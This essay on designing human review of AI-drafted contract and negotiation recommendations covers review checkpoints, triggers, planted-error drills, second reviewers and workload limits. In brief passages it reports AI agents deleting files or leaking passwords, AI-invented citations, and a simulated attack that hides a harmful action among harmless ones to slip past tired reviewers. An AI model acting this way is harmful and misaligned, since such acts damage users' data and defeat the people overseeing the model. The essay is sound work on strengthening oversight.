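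The game also made careful review difficult, because players had 60 seconds for each proposal and spent more than ten of them waiting for the AI. The cautious trades that many people preferred may build goodwill, which has no value in a game that ends after nine turns but may have some in a three-year supply contract. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that human review can lose value. It gives the director a reason to spend her time checking the facts behind a draft offer instead of softening the offer because it looks bold.

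### Improving a deal after agreeing the price

Reviewers can also improve a deal by looking for terms that both sides would welcome. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. In one group, an AI system then interviewed the buyer and seller separately and in confidence, and proposed a revised agreement. The revision replaced the original only if both accepted it.

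The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed this kind of procedure in 1985. People may reveal more once they have agreed on a price because the other side can no longer use the information to change it. A buyer who urgently needs the domain for a product launch will hide the deadline until the price is settled. She can then mention it and ask for a faster transfer, which the seller may be happy to provide.

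Of the 75 pairs in the analysis who had this help, 65 accepted the new agreement. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 cases and lowered it in two. Most of the changes covered matters people had not thought to settle. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements contained any terms besides the price, but all 75 proposals did, usually on when to pay and how to transfer the domain.

People who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without it. But Yang and Nyarko did not measure what the new terms were worth, and Project Deal is a reason not to treat satisfaction as a substitute for that measurement. The comparison group also had no interview, so the extra attention may explain some of the difference.

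This procedure would not help the purchasing director remove the indexation clause, because removing it would cost the supplier $400,000 and the supplier could refuse. The procedure works for changes that benefit both sides, so she has to notice any term that benefits only the supplier before she signs.

### From $20 items to $40 million contracts

The supplier's contract is about two million times as large as the average deal in Project Deal. There is no good reason to expect the 13% advantage for sellers with the stronger agent to carry over to this contract, where it would be worth more than $5 million. The employees were trading used goods with colleagues. A company making a $40 million purchase can get competing bids, hire lawyers and prepare for weeks, which should reduce the difference between a good agent and a poor one. On the other hand, the supplier has far more to gain from hiding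 a clause, and the contract is much more complicated than the sale of a bike.

The other experiments also involved little or no money. Yang and Nyarko's participants could earn a bonus of up to $3, and the chip traders earned an average bonus of $4.50. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the agents had no real money at stake. More importantly, none of these experiments compared people who approved a deal from a summary with people who read the underlying documents, so none directly measured the cost of shallow review. Court cases involve real losses and larger sums, but judges see only the deals that somebody challenges.

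### A merger approved after a 20-minute presentation

The best-known case concerns Trans Union, an American company that leased out railcars. In September 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, arranged to sell it to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, or about $690 million, when the shares were trading at about $38. The Supreme Court of Delaware's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) describes how the board approved the sale.

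Van Gorkom called a board meeting at a day's notice without telling most members what it was for. The merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study, and the board had no written summary of its terms. The board approved the agreement after about two hours, relying on Van Gorkom's 20-minute presentation and a few supporting statements. He signed it that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, before he or any other board member had read it.

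The most important omission was where the $55 came from. Van Gorkom had suggested the figure to Pritzker. He had based it on whether a buyer could borrow most of the purchase price and repay the loan from Trans Union's cash flow. That calculation shows what a buyer could finance, but not what the company is worth.

The board could have discovered this with a few questions. The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, told the meeting that $55 was within the range of a fair price, but "at the beginning of the range". Nobody asked him why, or asked to see his study. The court presumed he would have replied that his calculations were rough and not meant to value the company, and that senior managers considered the offer too low. Pritzker had demanded an answer by the following evening, but the board did not ask for more time or use the hours it had left.

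On October 8, the board approved changes to the agreement before anyone had written them down. Van Gorkom believed the changes would let Trans Union seek better offers freely. The documents he signed two days later did let the company look, but it could leave the deal with Pritzker only after completing a better one or signing a definitive agreement for one. General Electric's credit company was interested but would not bid unless Trans Union first cancelled its agreement with Pritzker. Pritzker refused, and the talks ended.

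The court found the board members grossly negligent. Delaware law protects board members who rely on reports from company officers, but the court held that the law required "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom's description of an agreement he had not read did not count as such a report. The court did not require an outside valuation and accepted that a company's managers could often provide a good one. An executive who presents an AI-written summary of a contract without reading the contract would be in much the same position as Van Gorkom.

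The cost of the shallow review to the shareholders is harder to measure, because nobody can know what a well-informed board would have obtained. The defendants later settled for $23.5 million, but a settlement also reflects the risk of continuing the case. The sale price was about 45% above the market price, and the holders of 69.9% of the shares voted for the sale. The search for other buyers produced no better deal, but the agreement had discouraged at least one of them from bidding.

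### How the law responded

The 1985 ruling in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* shocked business and the legal profession, according to *Proceduralism* (Mitchell, 2023). Open Casebook describes it as the only case in which Delaware courts held board members with no personal interest in a deal financially liable for a lack of care. Board members' liability insurance became much more expensive. In 1986 the Delaware legislature let companies adopt charter provisions that protect board members from paying damages for such failures, and these provisions are now standard.

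Delaware's current *General Corporation Law* allows similar protection for senior officers, except in claims brought by the company or on its behalf. A charter cannot protect directors or officers from liability for disloyalty, bad faith or taking an improper personal benefit. Open Casebook adds that a Delaware court would be unlikely to impose liability on the facts of *Van Gorkom* today, even without a charter provision.

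Board members still have a duty to inform themselves, but they now face less financial risk if they approve a summary without checking it. As with the purchasing director, most of the loss would fall on others. The Delaware Code requires every board member to be a natural person, so a board could not solve this problem by leaving the approval of a merger to software, even if an AI system drafted the case for it.

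### Documented losses

A smaller English case from the early 1990s shows the cost of an unread document more clearly. A company director signed, without reading it, an insurance form that his broker had filled out. The form wrongly answered a question about whether he had ever been a director of a company that went into liquidation. After a fire destroyed £174,000 of stock, the mistake allowed the insurer to refuse to pay. The director knew the correct answer and could have caught the mistake by reading one line.

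Both cases are older than AI-drafted recommendations. Companies now use AI in due diligence, the investigation a buyer carries out before acquiring a business. It can summarise thousands of documents, including accounts, contracts and lawsuits. In Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026), two lawyers warn that relying on this work without checking it could lead to claims of fraud or misrepresentation after the sale. They give the hypothetical example of a buyer who learns too late that the seller overstated its financial performance because an AI system assessed the figures wrongly, but they do not name a real deal that lost money in this way.

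They also argue that tools trained on standard contracts can find missing standard clauses but will miss subtle risks in specialised ones. This is plausible and would matter for an unusual indexation clause, but they cite no test of it.

Mistakes are more likely to become public when outsiders can check them. Courts have penalised lawyers for filing AI-invented citations, which the other side can look up. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report it had prepared for the Australian government with some help from an AI model. An academic had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist.

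Outsiders cannot know the lowest price a supplier would have accepted, and a company that finds a costly clause after signing has little reason to announce it. Unchecked AI work therefore probably leads to bad deals more often than public cases suggest, and those cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate. The director's company could measure its own rate of omitted clauses and misstated terms by randomly auditing signed contracts, but the audits would not show what better prices its negotiators could have obtained.

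## How to design the points at which a person reviews

An audit after signing would find the indexation clause too late for the director to negotiate it. To catch it earlier, the company has to decide where work stops for review, what the reviewer opens at each stop, and when a summary is not enough. A part of this procedure counts as tested if researchers have compared results with and without it, inferred if its support comes from a related setting, and untested if it is only a suggestion. Little of the evidence comes from workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is either controlled studies of artificial tasks or conceptual argument.

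### Approvals that did not prevent damage

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files, for instance by deleting them or leaking passwords. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. Inadequate user review was a factor in 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, often by switching on a mode that lets the agent run without asking. In 31, the request included too little information about what would happen, and some reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is in that file.

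People choose which incidents to report, so these counts don't show how often approval fails. Better approval would also solve only part of the problem, because the AI model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports and weaknesses in the software around it contributed to 218. Still, the two failures in user review have different causes. People stop reading requests when they face hundreds of them, and even a careful reader can't tell what they are approving if the request is uninformative.

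Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage could not be fully repaired. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It interrupts the work only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, which nobody can undo. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents using it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. Staging kept the damage reversible in these tests, though a tired user might still accept the harmful changes in the remaining three tasks. The director's company can do something similar by letting an AI agent draft offers freely but not send them.

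### When to open the data

Reviewers are poor judges of when a draft needs a closer look. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects. Those who missed a defect were often highly confident, partly because they had run generic checks that could not expose it.

Telling reviewers to look closely at anything "risky" doesn't solve this, because judgments of risk can vary. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three AI personas judged 125 actions by coding agents. The cautious persona labelled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. Human reviewers may disagree less, but a company can avoid much of the disagreement by writing down specific triggers for opening the data. The table lists seven triggers and shows how supporters of the three approaches would probably treat each one.

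| Trigger | Depth set by stakes | Depth set by expected gain | Less reliance on inspection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The step is hard to reverse | Accept | Accept if the likely loss justifies the time | Accept if the company can't make the step reversible | Inferred |
| An error would cost more than the check | Accept if the loss is large | Accept only after allowing for the chance of an error | Have an AI reviewer check first | Inferred |
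| One figure or clause decides the matter | Accept for large decisions | Accept, because the check is short | Have an AI reviewer check first | Inferred |
| A decisive claim has no source | Accept above the lowest tier | Accept | Return the draft automatically | Inferred |
| Sources conflict | Accept above the lowest tier | Accept | Send only the conflict to a person | Inferred |
| The other side supplied the data | Accept above the lowest tier | Accept if it gains from misleading the company | Require an outside source | Untested |
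| The kind of case is new | Accept if the stakes are high | Accept, because nobody knows the error rate | Accept, because nobody has tested the system on it | Inferred |

The main disagreement is over whether a draft needs close review whenever an error in it would cost more than the check. Taken literally, this trigger would send nearly everything to close review, so the company should first multiply the loss by the error rate. A $300 error in a small order costs more than an hour of the director's time at $200, but if only 5% of drafts contain such an error, the hour saves at most $15 on average.

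The evidence for the other triggers is uneven. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was much more likely to be wrong when its ratings were inconsistent, which is a reason to investigate conflicting sources. Flagging missing sources will cause more false alarms, since most of the errors Hirsch and colleagues found in AI-Q's reports were missing or incomplete citations, not inventions. Checking new kinds of case resembles the clinical monitors' visits after a site's first patients, but those visits were one part of a larger method. Auditors trust evidence from outside parties more than a company's own documents, but nobody seems to have measured whether AI drafts contain more errors when the other side supplied the data.

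The company has to look for these triggers in the contract file, as it does when sorting whole contracts, because most of them may not show up in a summary. It can then audit a random sample of the recommendations without triggers in depth.

### Where to place checkpoints

A late checkpoint lets an early mistake spoil all the work that follows, while too many checkpoints waste time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a scheduling problem. If a user finds a mistake at a checkpoint, they look back for the first wrong step and correct it, and the agent redoes everything from there. The expected time for one stretch of work is then

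time to confirm + Σ (chance that step *m* is the first wrong one) × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the work from step *m*)

Zhou and colleagues' software works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the total time. In their experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images or played a cooking game. Checkpoints during the task cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, compared with a single check at the end. They reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred having checkpoints during the task.

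Six of each person's seven trials contained an agent error, so the time savings would be smaller with more reliable agents. The model also measures only time, and Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions to future work. The study therefore tested early checkpoints as a way to save time, but their value in preventing costly commitments is an inference.

Suppose preparing a negotiation has three stages of 20 hours each, every stage has a 10% chance of a mistake that spoils the later ones, and a check takes two hours. Checking only at the end adds about 13 hours on average, including repeated work, while checking after each stage adds 12. The time saved is minor. The better reason to check before making the offer is that the company can redo its own analysis but can't withdraw a binding offer.

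At each checkpoint, the reviewer should see the original instruction, the exact action, its combined consequence and links to the evidence, as on the approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested. They also recommend a new check if the details of an action change after the review. For a contract, an approval should therefore cover one version of the text and lapse if anybody edits it.

### Who reviews, for how long and what they record

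The reviewer has to understand the subject, have access to the data and be able to refuse approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overruling the AI should not harm the reviewer's career, as it might if reviewers had to meet a target for the number of cases completed. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend that reviewers be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and reverse actions that have not yet taken effect. These conditions are sensible, but their effect on the number of errors caught is untested.

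The company should reserve the reviewer's time before the draft arrives. With the error rate and search time assumed earlier, the director needs about 4.6 hours for a contract that might contain a $400,000 error. She may stop when she has used that time, traced every decisive claim to a document and settled any conflict. If a required document is missing, she shouldn't approve, however long she has spent.

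Finding an error is a reason to keep looking. Suppose the director thinks the AI system gets either 0.5% or 9.5% of contracts wrong, and considers the two rates equally likely. One confirmed error makes the higher rate 19 times as likely as the lower one. Her estimate of the error rate then rises from 5% to about 9%, and the best checking time for the next contract increases from 4.6 hours to 5.2.

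The record should name the version of the contract, the documents the director opened, the claims she checked and anything she left unresolved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends written reasons for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing, and audits of a sample of agreements. To show that human approval is real, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. Approving a long contract after ten seconds is good evidence that nobody read it, but approving it after three hours proves much less, because the director may have left the file open while doing something else.

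### Planted errors

Airports have long tested reviewers with planted errors. Their software adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags, then notifies the security officer afterwards that the threat was fictional. At many airports, EU rules require officers who miss too many of these images to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

Planted test cases have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 X-ray images with fake threats added. After adjusting for how the researchers chose the images, 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. For threats projected onto loose items in a tray, the figure was 65%. Officers at that airport detected 88% of the planted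 threats, but they may have caught some of them only because the fakes were easy to recognise.

Planted errors can also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. They found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, whether spread through the task or grouped in the middle. But in another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. If this carries over to contracts, planting wrong totals won't help the director notice a missing clause.

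Adding a second reader may be as good a use of time as planting errors for one reader to find. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two independent readers with one reader who also saw many planted targets, at equal workload. The planted targets increased both detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve readers' ability to tell targets from harmless shapes. The participants searched for letters or artificial tumours, and the study had only seven pairs of first readers. The case for planting errors in AI-drafted recommendations is therefore inferred from tests on visual searches.

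In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a drill to monitor how much people depend on AI advice, but they give no data on how well it works. The organisation first assesses what might go wrong, then plants a mistake in the AI's advice that the person could have avoided without the AI. If the person accepts the mistake, the organisation stops them before harm results, explains the exercise and offers training if necessary. Where a false recommendation would always be too dangerous, as in the control of nuclear weapons, they would run the drill only in a separate training environment.

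The director's company could test her with errors planted in old contracts, or in live drafts that its software prevents anyone from sending. If she caught all of 20 planted errors, the company could be 95% confident that she catches at least 86% of errors like them. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) acknowledges that it is unclear how often to repeat such tests.

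### Second reviewers and rotation

A second reviewer helps less if each person relies on the other. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes a study of a simulated chemical plant in which pairs checked the automation no more in total than individuals did. In Skitka's study, adding a second crew member didn't reduce errors. In both studies, the two people worked at the same time.

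Cymek had pairs of people search images for a rare letter, one partner after the other. In the first experiment, the second partner couldn't see what the first had marked. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Two people who each found 40% independently would find about 64% between them, so sharing the task didn't make the pairs less effective. The pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

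In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, and first inspectors spent 8.9. When the marks stopped appearing, as if the first inspector had begun to miss targets, pairs still found 67% of the targets, almost as many as when the second inspector worked blind. The experiments therefore tested using a second reviewer who works separately, but the advantage of hiding the first reviewer's findings is inferred. Cymek cites an earlier study in which people checking a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors. Hiding the findings takes no extra work for the supplier's contract, because a lawyer can read the contract file before seeing the AI's draft or the director's notes.

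Rotating reviewers would prevent one person from approving the same system's work for months. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation and a second inspection of long runs of approvals, but they tested neither. Their data suggest that switching AI tools would not be enough. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, although the comparison was small. A drawback of rotation is that a new reviewer may not know what the supplier usually tries to include.

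A long run of approvals isn't proof of carelessness. If 5% of drafts contain an error, a perfect reviewer would still approve 20 in a row about 36% of the time. After such a run, the company should check some of the approved drafts.

### Limits on the number of approvals

Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When the queue exceeds the limit, the organisation slows the work, pauses less important agents or adds reviewers.

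Turan illustrates the reason with a simulated reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first *C* reviews and then tires. After *n* reviews, the reviewer's reliability is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

If *C* is 25, reliability falls to 60% at the 45th review and to its minimum of 20% at the 65th. When the software sent all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% it considered riskiest, 42% did. Both figures are high because the software was poor at judging difficult cases. The benefit of a limit is inferred from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, so the result supports having a limit but doesn't show where to set it.

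An opponent could exploit the same weakness. In the simulation, when the software sent most routine actions for review, an attacker who hid one harmful action behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. A supplier could likewise send a dozen trivial revisions before an important one.

The company can calculate a weekly limit on reviews from the time each one needs. If the director can spend 20 hours a week on reviews and each large contract takes 4.6 hours, she can review four a week. If ten arrive, the other six have to wait or go to somebody else. Reviewing all ten would leave her two hours for each.

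### The supplier's contract at three checkpoints

Companies already let AI agents bargain within limits that people set. According to Reid and colleagues, Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers this way. Suppose the director's company does the same and divides her 4.6 hours among three checkpoints. How to divide them is a judgement, since the formula gives only the total.

| Checkpoint | Documents the director opens | Time |
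|---|---|---|
| Before setting the negotiating limits | The company's requirements, past invoices, competing quotations and the agent's instructions | 1 hour |
| Before a binding offer | The supplier's quotation, its full draft contract, the agent's messages and the exact offer | 2.6 hours |
| Before signature | The final contract with every schedule, and a comparison with the approved version | 1 hour |

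**Before the director sets the limits**, the AI system recommends paying no more than $43 million. She first writes down her own estimate and its assumptions about prices over three years, which is a form of cognitive forcing. She then compares the recommendation with the competing quotations themselves. She sets the limit on the total three-year cost, including any increase linked to an index, and checks that the agent's instructions forbid it to reveal the limit. The indexation clause doesn't exist yet, but defining the limit this way gives somebody a reason to look for one.

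Before the binding offer, the agent recommends accepting the supplier's price of $40 million. Several triggers for a closer check apply, because the offer is hard to reverse, the pricing terms decide its value and the supplier wrote the contract. The director starts with the contract's pricing terms and finds the indexation clause. The company's finance team estimates that the clause will add $400,000, which still leaves the total well within the limit.

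The offer has not gone out, so the director can ask the supplier to remove the clause, cap the increase or reduce the price to $39.6 million. She also reads the agent's messages to see whether it disclosed the $43 million limit. The lawyer reads the same contract separately and lists every term that could change what the company pays or prevent it from leaving. If the director has missed the clause, the lawyer may still find it.

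**Before signature**, the director compares the final contract with the version she approved. The supplier agreed to remove the indexation clause, but the comparison would reveal an "annual adjustment" with the same effect. If the price or termination terms have changed, the contract goes back to the previous checkpoint. If nothing has changed, she approves the final version for signature and records her reasons.

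The procedure as a whole is untested. The company could compare it with a single check before signature by trying both on old contracts with planted clauses.

### How the same design can fail

A rushed review can fail even if everyone follows the rules. Suppose the supplier says its price expires at six o'clock, and the draft reaches the director at 5:40. If finding an error takes an hour on average, she has about a 28% chance of catching one. The record will still show that she reviewed the offer at the right checkpoint. A minimum review time would prevent this, but only if the company is willing to miss a deadline. The director could also ask for an extension, which Trans Union's board never did.

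A missing document is harder to notice. The supplier might put the indexation clause in a separate pricing schedule that nobody uploads. The AI system summarises the rest of the contract accurately, but a second reviewer doesn't help, because the director and the lawyer both read the same incomplete file. The software should compare the schedules named in the contract with the files it has received, and block approval until somebody supplies any that are missing.

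The review can also fail after the reviewer has found the clause. Suppose the company assigns the review to a junior buyer who has enough time and the complete file, but can't refuse a deal that a vice president wants to close by the end of the quarter. The buyer reports the $400,000 cost, the vice president tells him to proceed, and he signs. The company ends up with the same bad contract, even though its records show a careful review. The buyer needs the power to stop the offer, and a vice president who overrules him should have to sign the approval personally and write down why the clause is acceptable.
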